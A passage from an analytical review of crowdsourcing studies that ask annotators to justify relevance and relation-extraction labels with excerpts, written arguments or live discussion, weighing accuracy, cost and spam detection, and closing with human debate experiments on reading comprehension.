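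In the pilot, the researchers used gold labels from another TREC evaluation. The workers agreed with each other and with the researcher who judged the same pages, but not with TREC. The researchers examined the labels closely but never found out why. They argue that they might have been able to explain the disagreement if TREC's assessors had recorded their reasons. They then replaced the labels. Replacing a gold standard that disagrees with one's results can be a way of making those results look better, but the researchers scored both versions against the same labels, so there is no obvious reason the change would favour rationales.

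### An excerpt cannot prove that a page is irrelevant

An annotator can show that a page is relevant by copying one sentence, such as one that gives the address of a shelter with dogs for adoption, but can't show that a page is irrelevant this way, because the useful part may be elsewhere on the page. Film reviews do not have this problem, since a negative review contains criticism that the annotator can mark.

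Workers who chose "not relevant" most often copied a passage that summed up what the page was about. When the search was for the homepage of The Current, a programme on Minnesota Public Radio, one worker copied an advertisement for Adobe Flash Player, which makes it fairly clear that the page was about something else. Another worker copied a programming error, which left it unclear whether the whole page was broken or only part of it. A third copied what looked like Latin gibberish but was the filler text that web designers use on unfinished pages. Several workers used the fixed sentence meant for pages with images, and others wrote "N/A".

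This weakens the argument that faking a plausible excerpt takes about as much work as judging honestly. The argument may hold for "relevant", but almost any passage can be copied to support "not relevant". A worker could choose that label every time, copy the first two sentences of each page, and pass an automatic check that the text appears there. The worker would be right on 46 percent of these 700 pages.

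Kutlu and colleagues considered requiring excerpts only for pages that workers called relevant. They decided against it because "not relevant" would then have been the quicker answer, and workers might have chosen it more often. Requiring excerpts for both labels could instead bias honest workers towards "relevant", if those who cannot find a way to prove irrelevance choose "probably relevant". Separate accuracy figures for relevant and irrelevant pages would show whether workers favored one label, but the researchers give only overall figures.

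*ArTest* (2020), a later collection of relevance judgments, handled irrelevant pages differently. It contains 10,529 judgments of Arabic web pages for 50 topics, each with a rationale from the person who wrote the topic. According to Kutlu and colleagues, these judges copied an excerpt if the page was relevant. If it was irrelevant, they picked a reason from a list, such as that the page has no relevant information but links to a page that might, or typed their own if nothing on the list fitted. Such reasons let a judge make a claim about the whole page, which an excerpt cannot do. But a careless worker can pick a reason from a list as easily as a label, so the method suits judges whom the requester already trusts.

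### Dropping labels whose excerpts match nobody else's

McDonnell and colleagues then tested whether the excerpts were useful. They expected accurate workers to copy similar passages, so a label might be bad if its excerpt resembles no other. To measure the similarity of two excerpts, they found the longest run of text that both contain, then the longest shared runs on either side of it, and so on. The score is the proportion of characters that match, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical excerpts.

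The better method sets a separate similarity threshold for each page. It finds the two most similar excerpts and rounds their similarity score down to the nearest tenth to get the threshold. It then keeps every label whose excerpt scores at least that high with another excerpt, and counts the remaining labels as votes.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben call a page relevant, while Cal, Dee and Eve call it not relevant, so the majority label is "not relevant". Ann's and Ben's excerpts have a similarity of 0.87, Ben's and Cal's 0.81, and Ann's and Cal's 0.74. Dee's and Eve's excerpts have a similarity below 0.3 with every other excerpt. The highest score is 0.87, so the threshold is 0.8. Ann and Ben stay because their excerpts match each other, and Cal stays because his matches Ben's. Dee and Eve drop out, and the label changes to "relevant" by two votes to one.

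This filter raised the accuracy of five rationale judgments from 92 to 96 percent on the yes-or-no question and from 84 to 91 percent on the three-level scale. A simpler filter, which always kept the three labels with the most similar excerpts, reached 93 and 91 percent. These further gains come from using the excerpts, not just from asking for them. On the yes-or-no question, the first filter corrected a net total of about 28 of the 700 pages.

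The filter assumes that workers who copy the same passage are more likely to be right, which is not always true. Two careless workers who both copy the opening lines of a page will match perfectly, and this can cause the filter to remove three careful workers who each found different evidence. The fixed sentence for unhelpful text creates a similar problem, because the researchers treated it as an ordinary excerpt. If two workers type it, their similarity is 1, the threshold becomes 1, and the rule drops anyone whose excerpt doesn't exactly match another worker's.

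The threshold also falls when workers choose dissimilar excerpts, which can make it useless. If the two most similar excerpts on a page score only 0.15, the threshold is 0.1, and the filter keeps labels whose excerpts overlap very little. This is most likely on irrelevant pages, where honest workers have no particular passage to agree on. The researchers chose the rounding rule arbitrarily, and the same filter lowered accuracy in their larger study.

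### Having a second worker review the first

The researchers also used the excerpts to help a second worker check the first. The reviewer read that a searcher called Alice had typed the query and that someone called Tom had judged the page. They saw the page, Tom's label and his excerpt. They then said whether Tom was right, chose a new label if not, and explained the decision in their own words. Four reviewers checked each page, and a review by an experienced worker took 26 seconds on average.

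In one case from the dog-adoption search, Tom marked a page "definitely not relevant" but copied a passage from it about dogs that needed new homes and their adoption fees. The reviewer changed the label to "definitely relevant" and wrote that Tom's passage showed why the page was useful. Tom had probably clicked the wrong button, a mistake the reviewer could not have detected from the label alone.

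Tom had judged a page of rescue dogs definitely relevant. Another reviewer lowered this to "probably relevant" because the site was Australian and they suspected Alice wanted a dog in the United States. Tom hadn't mentioned location, and the task description didn't say where Alice lived. The comment explains the reviewer's choice and also shows that whoever wrote the search topic left out a detail that matters to someone looking for a dog.

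The first worker was wrong on 22 percent of pages. Reviewers corrected the labels on 18 percent of pages and turned no correct label into a wrong one, which raised accuracy to 96 percent. Kutlu and colleagues attribute this to "the second-stage reviewer", but the 96 percent they report is for the majority of four reviewers.

With only one reviewer, accuracy was 85 percent. The researchers counted a page as not relevant whenever the worker and reviewer disagreed, so a reviewer's correct change from "not relevant" to "relevant" had no effect. Accepting the reviewer's label might have been more accurate. A worker and one reviewer still matched the accuracy of five plain votes and did better than two separate rationale judgments, which were hardly more accurate than one.

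It is less clear why review worked so well, because the researchers did not separately test the effects of Tom's label, his excerpt and the requirement that reviewers explain themselves. A version with the label but no excerpt would have shown how much the excerpt contributed. Reviewers also agreed with each other more than workers in any other version, with a kappa of 0.85 on the yes-or-no question. Some of that agreement may be due to all four having seen the same answer from Tom, but deference cannot explain all of it, since they overruled most of his mistakes.

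### One rationale or several plain votes

For a requester, the practical choice is often between one judgment with a rationale and several without. The simplest calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If each plain worker is right 65 percent of the time, the chance that at least three out of five are right is

0.65⁵ + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² ≈ 0.76

The terms are the chances that exactly five, four and three workers are right. A majority of five plain votes would therefore be right 76 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for one worker who has to give a rationale. Reaching 80 percent would take seven plain votes, which would cost 35 cents at five cents each, while the single rationale judgment costs five cents.

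In the observed results, five plain judgments were more accurate than one judgment with a rationale, reaching 84 percent by majority vote and 86 percent with the Dawid-Skene method. In a talk on the experiment, McDonnell and colleagues describe the single rationale judgment as "only marginally lower" in accuracy than five plain ones.

Five votes did better than the independence calculation predicts. This is surprising because workers usually find the same pages hard, and shared mistakes make a vote less accurate than independent ones would. One possible reason is that the researchers counted votes on the four-point scale before merging the labels. If two of five workers correctly choose "definitely relevant" and the other three split between the two "not relevant" labels, the right answer ties for first place, whereas it would lose a yes-or-no vote.

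Even so, the published figures are hard to reconcile. A kappa of 0.61 means that workers disagreed 39 percent as often as they would by chance. Chance disagreement on a yes-or-no question is at most 50 percent, so two workers gave different answers at most about 20 percent of the time. Voting can only correct mistakes on pages where workers disagree, so a simple yes-or-no vote could raise accuracy from 65 percent to at most 78, but the reported figure is 84. The rationale version has the same problem, with a limit of about 87 percent and a reported 92. Counting votes on a four-point scale may explain some of the gap, but the exact numbers are less reliable than the direction of the result.

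The cost comparison also depends on the price of a rationale. The table uses the observed accuracies and a fixed price of five cents for a plain label. A judgment with a rationale costs five cents (as in this experiment), seven cents, or ten cents (as in the pilot). The seven-cent price follows the ratio that Joshi and colleagues used when they paid 25 cents for a label and 35 cents for a label with highlights.

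| Judgments per page | Accuracy | Cost at 5¢ per rationale | At 7¢ | At 10¢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain | 65% | 5¢ | 5¢ | 5¢ |
| One with rationale | 80% | 5¢ | 7¢ | 10¢ |
| Five plain | 84% | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Three with rationale | nearly 90% | 15¢ | 21¢ | 30¢ |
| Five with rationale | 92% | 25¢ | 35¢ | 50¢ |

If 80 percent accuracy is enough, one rationale judgment is worth buying even at twice the price of a plain vote, because two plain votes were barely better than one. For higher accuracy, the price matters more. Three rationale judgments were about five points more accurate than five plain votes, and they cost less in total if each costs under about 8.3 cents. At ten cents each, they cost five cents more per page, and the requester has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth it.

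More plain votes might also have closed the gap. Their accuracy was still rising at five votes, while the accuracy of rationale judgments rose only a little after three. The researchers collected at most five votes per page, so they did not test whether seven or nine plain votes would have been enough.

A requester could also spend some of the money on screening workers. Kutlu and colleagues describe an earlier relevance experiment by Hosseini and colleagues (2012), in which a stricter task design raised the accuracy of three combined judgments from 75 to 82 percent. The stricter design used more test questions and advertised each topic to attract people who knew about it. It also asked workers for the first word of the sentence that decided their judgment, which is close to a one-word rationale. Hosseini and colleagues made all these changes at once, so we can't tell how much the one-word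 question contributed.

All of these costs apply only if the accuracy figures hold for other pages and other workers. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, five rationale judgments per page matched the gold label only about 80 percent of the time.

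## The same design on 25,000 relevance judgments

For *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu and colleagues repeated the excerpt task on a much larger set of web pages. They took 100 pages for each of 50 search topics from TREC's 2014 web evaluation, and five Mechanical Turk workers judged each page and copied an excerpt to support their label. Nine pages received only four judgments each. Without them, the set has 4,991 pages and 24,955 judgments, which the researchers published with the excerpts as the WebCrowd25k dataset.

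The majority vote matched TREC's yes-or-no label on 79.9 percent of pages, compared with 92 percent in the first study. Filtering out labels whose excerpts matched no other annotator's had raised accuracy before, but this time it lowered accuracy to 77.9 percent.

### Why accuracy fell

Every worker had to copy an excerpt, so the study cannot measure the effect of requiring one. Labels without excerpts might have done as well on these pages, or much worse, so the drop from 92 to 80 percent doesn't show that excerpts had stopped helping.

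Kutlu and colleagues list several differences between the studies without testing most of them. The topics and pages were new. Workers saw saved copies of the pages, as TREC's assessors had, instead of the live versions. This should have made their judgments more similar to the assessors', but some copies had lost their images or redirected to another page. The new sample favoured pages that search engines had ranked highly, while the first was largely random. The researchers also list a pay cut, but they were probably comparing the pay with the pilot's. TREC's scale had grown to six levels, and a page that provided only "some information" counted as relevant.

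The researchers also changed the order of the work. In the first study, workers might switch topics from one page to the next, but in the new one they finished all the available pages on a topic before moving on, as TREC's assessors do. To test this change separately, the researchers collected five judgments per page in each order for 370 of the pages. Majority-vote accuracy was 78.1 percent with one topic at a time and 67.3 percent with topics mixed. Workers who kept switching topics tended to overrate pages, perhaps because they never settled on how much information was enough.

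That gain of about 11 points is larger than the 8 points excerpts added to the majority vote in the first study, and changing the order adds no expense. The gain also makes the overall drop harder to explain. The first study mixed its topics, so it is fairer to compare 92 percent on the old pages with 67 percent on the new ones.

In the published vote counts, individual workers matched TREC about 73 percent of the time, down from 80 percent in the first study. If their errors were independent, a majority of five would have matched TREC on about 87 percent of pages, but it matched on only 80 percent. So workers often disagreed with TREC on the same pages, which voting cannot correct. This would happen if a topic description misled most of them, or if TREC's label was wrong and most of them were right.

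The workers' labels were still good enough for comparing search systems. Ranking the systems by the workers' labels instead of TREC's labels for the same pages changed the order of fewer than 3 percent of pairs of systems. When the researchers put random errors into 20 percent of TREC's labels, about 6 percent of pairs changed order. The workers' disagreements with TREC were evidently mostly on pages that have little effect on the ranking.

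### Comparisons with other relevance experiments

*Studying Topical Relevance with Evidence-based Crowdsourcing* (Inel, Haralabopoulos and colleagues, 2018) did test the task without the requirement. Workers judged whether short New York Times articles were relevant to a topic. Each of the four versions of the task ran twice, once with labels alone and once with workers also required to highlight the words they based the label on. Fifteen workers judged each of about 120 articles in every version.

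The table gives F1 scores for finding relevant articles, measured against labels that three of the researchers had agreed on. F1 is high only if workers find most of the relevant articles and include few irrelevant ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Label only | Label and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article, three-level scale merged to yes or no | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Whole article, yes or no | 0.90 | 0.85 |
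| Paragraphs in order, yes or no | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Paragraphs shuffled, yes or no | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Inel and colleagues conclude that highlighting makes workers more accurate. The table supports this only weakly, since the score rose clearly in two versions, barely moved in one and fell in another. With 120 articles, a difference of 0.05 is about six articles. For each version, the researchers also chose the cut-off between "relevant" and "not relevant" that gave the best score on these same articles, which adds more noise.

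A large gain was unlikely because the platform had already rated these workers as experienced and accurate, and combining judgments from fifteen of them corrects many individual mistakes. The first excerpt study used unscreened workers, and its gain was much bigger for single judgments than for votes.

*Mix and Match* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) compares the 2014 judgments with an older collection of Mechanical Turk judgments that did not use the excerpt design. The older collection is a poor comparison group because it covers different pages and its gold labels come from the same TREC evaluation whose labels the researchers had found inexplicable in their pilot. Majority votes matched TREC on 80 percent of pages in the new collection and 65 percent in the old one.

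The comparison is more useful for checking whether asking for excerpts pushes workers towards "relevant", which it might do because it is hard to prove irrelevance with a passage. On the 2014 pages, workers called a page relevant against TREC's label in 14 percent of cases and made the opposite mistake in 6 percent. In the older collection, the figures were 25 and 10 percent. The ratios are similar, so there is no sign that the excerpts caused the lean towards "relevant".

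### Catching careless workers

A program checked whether each excerpt appeared on the page it was supposed to come from, and found that 2,878 (11.5 percent) came from another document. Kutlu and colleagues treat these excerpts as spam, and most of them probably are, but some could be honest mistakes. For example, if a worker's copy command fails, the next paste inserts the passage copied from the previous page.

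The case for requiring excerpts assumed that faking one takes about as much work as judging honestly. These workers found it quicker to paste text they already had, so the requirement alone did not deter them. A requester could run the same check when the work comes in and reject any excerpt that isn't on the page, but a careless worker could then copy the first two sentences instead.

The check would still catch most of the spam. When the researchers inspected 1,000 judgments by hand, 78 percent of those they classed as spam had an excerpt from another document. The rest had signs of spam that are harder to detect automatically, such as a worker reporting that a page had failed to load and then supplying an excerpt from it. How often workers paste irrelevant text probably depends on the task. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?*, only 2 percent of workers consistently used text from the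 task's own interface or from random web pages.

Having workers judge one topic at a time concentrated the spam. For a topic about the ten worst tornadoes in the United States, 46 percent of judgments were spam. If spam made up 11.5 percent of judgments and was spread evenly, it would supply at least three of the five votes on about 1 percent of pages, compared with about 43 percent of pages at the 46 percent rate. A requester who uses this order should limit how many pages one worker can judge per topic, or check the excerpts as they arrive.

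Removing the spam would probably not have closed the gap with the first study. If the 2,878 judgments were right half the time, as guesses would be, the rest matched TREC about 76 percent of the time. That is below the 80 percent that individual workers reached in the first study, with any careless work included.

Speed is a less reliable sign of carelessness than a misplaced excerpt. In *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks*, Han and colleagues (2020) interviewed and surveyed workers and logged their clicks, keystrokes and keyboard shortcuts while they judged relevance. Highly experienced workers used shortcuts that let them finish sooner and earn more per hour. Kutlu and colleagues (2020) add that workers in this study also had to justify their judgments in their own words, that some experienced workers used scripts, and that both experienced and inexperienced workers sped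 up with practice. Han and colleagues compared how much the two groups sped up, separately for judging and for justifying.

These shortcuts are another possible explanation for why workers in the first excerpt study who had done many pages needed only two extra seconds to supply an excerpt. They may have become quick at copying and pasting, not necessarily at finding evidence. Someone new to crowd work would have to learn both skills.

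### What the excerpts showed about mistakes

Kutlu and colleagues examined 200 pages on which the majority vote disagreed with TREC, along with all five workers' labels and excerpts for each page. They attributed 367 of the 1,000 judgments to human error. The table shows how they used the excerpts to sort these errors.

| Type of error | Share of errors | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Missed relevant content | 41% | "Not relevant", with an unrelated excerpt, although the page had clear evidence |
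| Misunderstood the topic | 40% | "Relevant", with an excerpt that answers a different question |
| Spam | 16% | An excerpt from another document, or another sign of ignoring the instructions |
| Label contradicts the excerpt | 3% | "Definitely not relevant", with a clearly relevant excerpt |

The last type is the easiest to recognise. One worker who was asked to find quotes from Sun Tzu copied a sentence beginning "sun tzu said" but marked the page "definitely not relevant". The worker had found the evidence and then probably clicked too fast or misread the scale.

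Misunderstandings are harder to spot from a label alone. One topic asked for the website of the Wilson's Disease Association. Many workers marked pages as relevant and copied a description of the disease, apparently thinking that anyone looking for the association would want to read about the disease. In the inspected sample, 46 of the 80 judgments on this topic came from workers who had misunderstood it. A requester who saw these excerpts early could reword the topic description before paying for the remaining judgments.

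This kind of mistake may also explain why the filter did harm. Workers who misread a topic in the same way are likely to copy similar passages, so the filter would keep their labels and could remove the labels of workers who understood the topic.

The excerpts gave the researchers less information when workers chose "not relevant". An unrelated excerpt might mean that the worker missed the useful part of the page, or saw it and thought it insufficient. Missed content made up 69 percent of errors on very long pages and 83 percent on badly written or designed pages. These figures come from only 21 and 31 pages, but they are consistent with a limitation of the method, which lets a worker supply an excerpt without reading the whole page.

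Even a well-chosen excerpt may not explain the worker's label. On a page about how to identify a Norway spruce, four workers copied passages covering the same sentences about the tree's height and its hairless, orange-brown shoots. Two of them marked the page "definitely relevant", one "probably relevant" and one "probably not relevant". They had found the same evidence but disagreed about how much of it a searcher would need, which the excerpts could not show.

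The excerpts also suggest that workers chose some of the correct labels by chance. Of the 1,000 judgments, 512 matched the researchers' own view of the page, but about 27 percent of those matches looked accidental. A worker who pastes a passage from the wrong page has probably not judged the right one, but still has a good chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The share is probably lower across the whole dataset, because most workers disagreed with TREC on each of these 200 pages. Still, accuracy figures count lucky guesses as correct, and a requester who has only the labels cannot identify them.

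### Checking the official labels

Two of the researchers first judged the 200 disputed pages without seeing anyone else's labels. They then looked at the labels and excerpts, decided whether they agreed with TREC, and met to settle their differences. The whole analysis took about 30 hours, or nine minutes per page.

They agreed with TREC on 103 pages (51.5 percent) and disagreed on 97. In 46 of the disagreements they differed only slightly, meaning they found TREC's label reasonable too. They attributed 21.5 percent of the 200 TREC labels to human error and another 20 percent to different ideas of what counts as relevant.

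The sample included extra pages on which few or no workers had agreed with TREC. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that they would disagree with TREC in 47 percent of all disputes. Correcting those labels would raise the majority vote's accuracy from 80 to about 89 percent, and correcting only the clear errors would raise it to about 85. But these corrections can only raise the workers' measured accuracy, because nobody rechecked the pages on which workers and TREC agreed. Some of those labels may be wrong too.

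The 97 labels also may not all have been mistakes. TREC usually has the same person write a topic and judge its pages, so the assessor knows what the search was for. On a topic about folk remedies for a sore throat, the assessor seems to have decided that home and herbal remedies didn't count. The researchers sided with the workers on eight of the nine pages they inspected for this topic, mostly because the description was ambiguous. If the assessor wanted a narrower kind of remedy, the labels were right and the description was incomplete.

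Other researchers have also found TREC's labels hard to reproduce. Inel and colleagues disagreed with TREC's yes-or-no label on 24 of their 120 news articles, and in 18 of those cases they thought the article was relevant and TREC's assessor did not. These three careful researchers thus matched TREC 80 percent of the time, the same rate as the majority vote on the 2014 web pages. In the first excerpt study, by contrast, a researcher matched TREC's labels on 95 percent of the pages checked. Part of the drop from 92 to 80 percent may therefore come from less reproducible gold labels rather than from the task design.

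Kutlu and colleagues argue that rationales can expose errors in a gold standard because a worker who disagrees with it can point to evidence. That is plausible, but the 2018 analysis did not test it. The researchers read every page themselves and did not compare auditors who had the excerpts with auditors who had only the labels.

The researchers disagreed with TREC's label more often when fewer workers agreed with it. They disagreed 37 percent of the time when two of the five workers agreed with TREC, 54 percent when only one did, and 58 percent when none did. A requester without any excerpts could therefore start by rechecking the labels that the fewest workers agreed with.

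The researchers had no rationales from TREC's assessors, so they could see why a worker had erred but could only guess at the reasons behind an official label. *ArTest*, the Arabic collection, fills this gap because its judges wrote the topics themselves. Its creators based their fixed list of reasons a page might be irrelevant on the 2018 analysis.

The list of reasons for irrelevance includes one for pages whose only useful content is a link. TREC's instructions treated such pages as irrelevant, but in 7 percent of the inspected cases its assessors had marked one relevant. One page, for example, linked to the lyrics of "Feliz Navidad" but didn't contain them. Including this reason on the list reminds judges of the rule as they work. A fixed list would have helped less with the sore-throat topic, because an assessor could have ticked "no relevant information" for a page of herbal remedies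 without revealing that herbal remedies didn't count.

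## Written arguments in relation extraction and image labelling

An excerpt can show what an annotator noticed, but not which rule they applied. The rules matter in relation extraction, where annotators mark the facts a sentence states so that a program can learn to extract such facts from text. One such fact is that a person lived in a place. Under the official guidelines, anyone who has held national office in a country counts as having lived there, but someone who was born or works in a city may not have lived there. Annotators must also ignore anything they know that the sentence doesn't support.

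In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked Mechanical Turk workers to defend their answers in their own words, then showed these arguments to workers who had given the opposite answer. Accuracy rose, but probably more because workers read each other's arguments than because they wrote their own.

### Assess, justify, reconsider

In one question, workers had to decide whether Bush lived in the United States. Their only evidence was a sentence about the country's need to offer compromises, an idea that "Bush and his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice" took little interest in.

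The worker first answers true or false (the assess step), then types a reason into a box with no length limit (the justify step). In the reconsider step, they read another worker's argument for the opposite answer and keep or change their own.

The correct answer is "true". One worker argued that a man with a secretary of state must be the president, and that a president, as a national official, counts as having lived in the country. Another suggested that Bush might lead another country involved in the negotiations. Both were among the more accurate workers overall. Less accurate workers wrote things like "He was president", which relies on knowledge outside the sentence.

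The full MicroTalk system asks only for the arguments it needs. Suppose five workers answer true, true, false, false and true. The first writes an argument for "true", so the second does not have to. The third writes an argument for "false" and then reads the first worker's argument. The fourth also reads the first worker's argument, and the fifth reads the third worker's. If the third worker switches to "true", the system discards their argument for "false".

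### What the 66 percent measures

Drapeau and colleagues first tested the three steps on ten hard sentences, without the shortcuts of the full system. One group of workers only gave answers, while the other went through all three steps for every sentence and read arguments by the most accurate workers from an earlier run.

| Group | Workers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answered only | 51 | 59% |
| All three steps, initial answers | 116 | 66% |
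| All three steps, after reconsidering | 116 | 71% |

Both figures for the second group are significantly higher than 59 percent (p = 0.022 and p = 0.0003). Drapeau and colleagues cannot tell whether justifying, reconsidering or both caused the gain. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, but they could not rule out that different kinds of workers stayed with each task.

Workers gave each initial answer before they wrote anything about that sentence, so writing a reason for that answer cannot have caused the rise from 59 to 66 percent. They may have been more careful because they knew they would have to explain themselves. They may also have learned from the earlier sentences, but by then they had read other people's arguments as well as written their own.

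Pay also differed. Drapeau and colleagues offered a five-cent bonus for each good argument and another five cents for each correct answer after reconsidering, but offered neither bonus to workers who only answered.

The choice of sentences is another problem. Drapeau and colleagues used 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard, and the correct answer to all 20 was "true". Anything that made workers more willing to answer "true" would therefore have looked like better judgment. Requiring reasons could have this effect, because the guidelines include a reason for "true" (national officials live in their country), while the case for "false" is often just that the sentence doesn't give enough information. The test included no false claims, so its results can't show how much this mattered.

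Even the group that only answered had written some justifications, because everyone had to justify their answers to five practice questions and get at least three right before the experiment began. All the workers had also completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks, with 97 percent accepted. This screening left fewer careless workers for the writing requirement to deter.

### Screening workers by how they write

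In an early version of MicroTalk, bad arguments talked almost as many workers out of right answers as good arguments talked out of wrong ones. Drapeau and colleagues looked for a way to find workers who could tell the difference. Questions from the American law school admission test gave unpromising results. They settled on the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, a readability score, of the reasons that workers wrote for the practice questions:

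grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula gives higher scores to long words and long sentences, whether or not the reasoning is sound. "He was president" scores about 5, and the argument about the secretary of state, a single 33-word sentence, scores about 14. The argument that Bush might lead another country scores about 12, even though it supports the wrong answer.

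Even so, the screen identified workers who gained more from arguments. Drapeau and colleagues called workers "discerning" if their reasons scored above the median on at least four of the five practice questions. These workers' accuracy rose from 63 to 78 percent after they reconsidered their answers, while the whole group's rose from 66 to 71 percent. Discerning workers were no better at answering alone, so their advantage came from how they responded to arguments.

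Drapeau and colleagues applied the screen after collecting the answers, and they had tried other screens first, so some of the advantage may be luck. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) tried the same screen in pilot experiments on the same task. It had little effect and left them with far fewer workers, so they focused on training instead.

### Why more votes did not help

Workers took a median of 25 minutes to finish twenty sentences with MicroTalk and 15 minutes when they only answered. A requester could instead spend the money for the extra time on more plain votes, which had worked well for web pages.

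Drapeau and colleagues used a simulation to compare MicroTalk with collecting only answers. They repeatedly drew answers from 37 MicroTalk workers and 68 workers who had only answered, priced each step at five cents, and allowed up to $1.20 per sentence. Plain answers reached 58 percent accuracy by majority vote and 64 percent with a method that gives more weight to reliable workers. MicroTalk with screened workers and the same weighting reached 84 percent. Kutlu and colleagues later misreported this result, writing that extra labels were more accurate for the same money.

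Plain votes stopped helping after three or four workers because the majority was wrong on many of these sentences. If each worker has a 40 percent chance of being right about a sentence, a majority of five is right only

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² ≈ 32 percent

of the time, and adding workers makes this worse. An argument can rescue such a sentence, because one worker who remembers the rule about national officials can remind the others. On ordinary sentences, where most workers are right, the advantage would be much smaller.

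The 84 percent also depends on the screen. Without it, MicroTalk did only about as well as plain votes at 30 cents per sentence. The simulated budget apparently left out the bonuses and the cost of training people who then failed the screen, so a requester should expect to pay more than that budget.

### Letting workers argue live

A MicroTalk worker reads an argument that someone wrote earlier for anyone who disagreed, so the argument may not address the reason for that worker's mistake. Cicero instead pairs two workers who disagree and lets them discuss the question by chat. On the "lived in" task, the chat begins with the reasons both workers have already written. Chen and colleagues also rewrote the guidelines as five named rules that workers could cite, and trained workers to recognize a good argument.

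The test of Cicero used 23 sentences, including the 20 from MicroTalk. Discussion raised workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points over their initial answers, while a re-creation of MicroTalk raised it by 6.8 points (p = 0.0143). Only 38 workers, split into three batches, took part in the discussions, and only 12 in the re-creation. Since at least 20 of the 23 correct answers were "true", accuracy could again have risen because workers answered "true" more often, rather than because they judged better.

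Discussion also took much longer than reconsidering alone. A chat took each worker an average of 225 seconds, partly because workers had to wait for replies, while reconsidering after one stored argument took 14 seconds. Workers who discussed had about one chat per sentence. The others did not have to reconsider every answer, so they spent only about ten seconds per sentence reconsidering. Chen and colleagues recommend discussion only for the hardest or most important items.

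They also tried a word puzzle based on the board game Codenames. The player must choose the word related to one of the positive clues but to none of the negative ones. For example, with "suit" and "tie" as positive clues and "corporation" and "speed" as negative ones, "card" is a better answer than "business" or "knot". The real puzzles had seven to ten options, too many for a worker to write an argument against each in advance.

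Accuracy on the puzzles rose from 66.7 to 98.8 percent, or from 56 to 83 correct answers out of 84 (12 workers answered seven puzzles each). For a group that did not argue, Chen and colleagues report only the accuracy on one new puzzle at the end (46.7 percent, against 52.0 for workers who had discussed), so it is unclear how much a second look alone would have helped. Workers had about six chats each and could pass on what they had learned. One worker told a partner about first choosing "window" but then meeting someone with a good case for "bridge". A convincing answer could spread through the group this way, so the 84 final answers were far from independent.

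Workers might also improve just because they get to reconsider their answers. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tested this on MicroTalk's sentences in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. All workers first chose a label and highlighted the evidence for it. Later, 24 workers simply reconsidered their answers, and another 26 did so after seeing how others had voted. A further 316 joined discussion groups of three, where each had to write at least one comment in each of two rounds before reconsidering.

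Only discussion produced significantly better answers than the initial ones. This suggests that workers need to hear why someone disagrees, not just that someone does. But the two smaller groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. When workers marked a sentence "irresolvable", Schaekermann and colleagues left that answer out of the scores, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

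Discussion groups were more likely to settle on the right answer when one member wrote much more than another. This would be surprising if writing itself improved judgment, because equal contributions should then work better. Perhaps the member who understood the rule did most of the explaining. Long, balanced exchanges may also have occurred mainly on hard sentences.

### Reasons for image labels

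Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) also had workers explain their disagreements, in a system called Revolt. According to Kutlu and colleagues, workers label images, explain their labels where they disagree, and then review each other's explanations. Kutlu and colleagues report that asking for explanations alone did not make the labels more accurate. Their brief account of Revolt is weak evidence, because they give no figures and misreported MicroTalk's budget comparison in the same discussion.

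The result is plausible, though, because Revolt was for categories that the requester had not fully defined. According to Schaekermann and colleagues, the idea was to study the disagreements afterwards instead of writing complete guidelines first. For example, a requester who wants pictures of cars might not have considered toy cars. A worker can write "this is a toy", which is a good reason for hesitating, and still have no way to know which label the requester wants. The requester can read the explanation, decide about toys once and label all such pictures the same way. The explanation is then useful even though writing it did not make the worker more accurate.

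The "lived in" task is different because the rule already exists. A worker who has forgotten it can look it up while writing a reason, or learn it from another worker's reason.

### Reading arguments for both answers

MicroTalk's designers had also tried showing workers an argument for each answer before they made their first choice, but this did not make the workers more likely to be right. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, found much the same in a larger experiment. They were studying debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them, but people wrote all the arguments in their experiment.

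Fourteen experienced writers, hired for the study, read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. For each question, a writer argued for one of two answers, without being told whether it was correct, and selected up to three short passages as support. Then 194 Mechanical Turk workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. The workers always had the story, sometimes with the selected passages for both answers, and sometimes with the arguments as well.

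| What workers could read | Accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 69 seconds |
| Story and passages | 73.3% | 54 seconds |
| Story, passages and arguments | 71.7% | 57 seconds |

The passages made workers faster and more accurate, even though half of them supported wrong answers. They may have helped partly by showing workers where to look, since clicking on a passage took the worker to that place in the story. The written arguments had no measurable further benefit.

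A question about what showed a space pilot's humility suggests why. The correct answer was that he did not expect to be treated as a celebrity in a fashionable bar. The other answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch, and the writer who defended it pointed out that the pilot cared little for status symbols. Both arguments cited real passages and sound reasonable to someone with a minute and a half to check them.

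The writers also had more reason to mislead than MicroTalk's workers, who were defending answers they believed. The writers earned a 10-cent bonus each time a judge chose a correct answer they had argued for, and 50 cents each time a judge chose an incorrect one. Of the 91 workers who completed a survey afterwards, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them after finding them misleading. Those who said they read the arguments were not significantly more accurate than those who ignored them.

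Parrish and colleagues wondered whether the arguments had failed because they did not respond to each other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added written counter-arguments, gave readers five minutes per judgment and used only the 16 best judges from a pilot. These judges chose correctly 74.8 percent of the time with the story and passages alone, 72.8 percent when they also had arguments, and 72.2 percent when they had counter-arguments as well. The differences are not significant, and there is no sign that the arguments helped.

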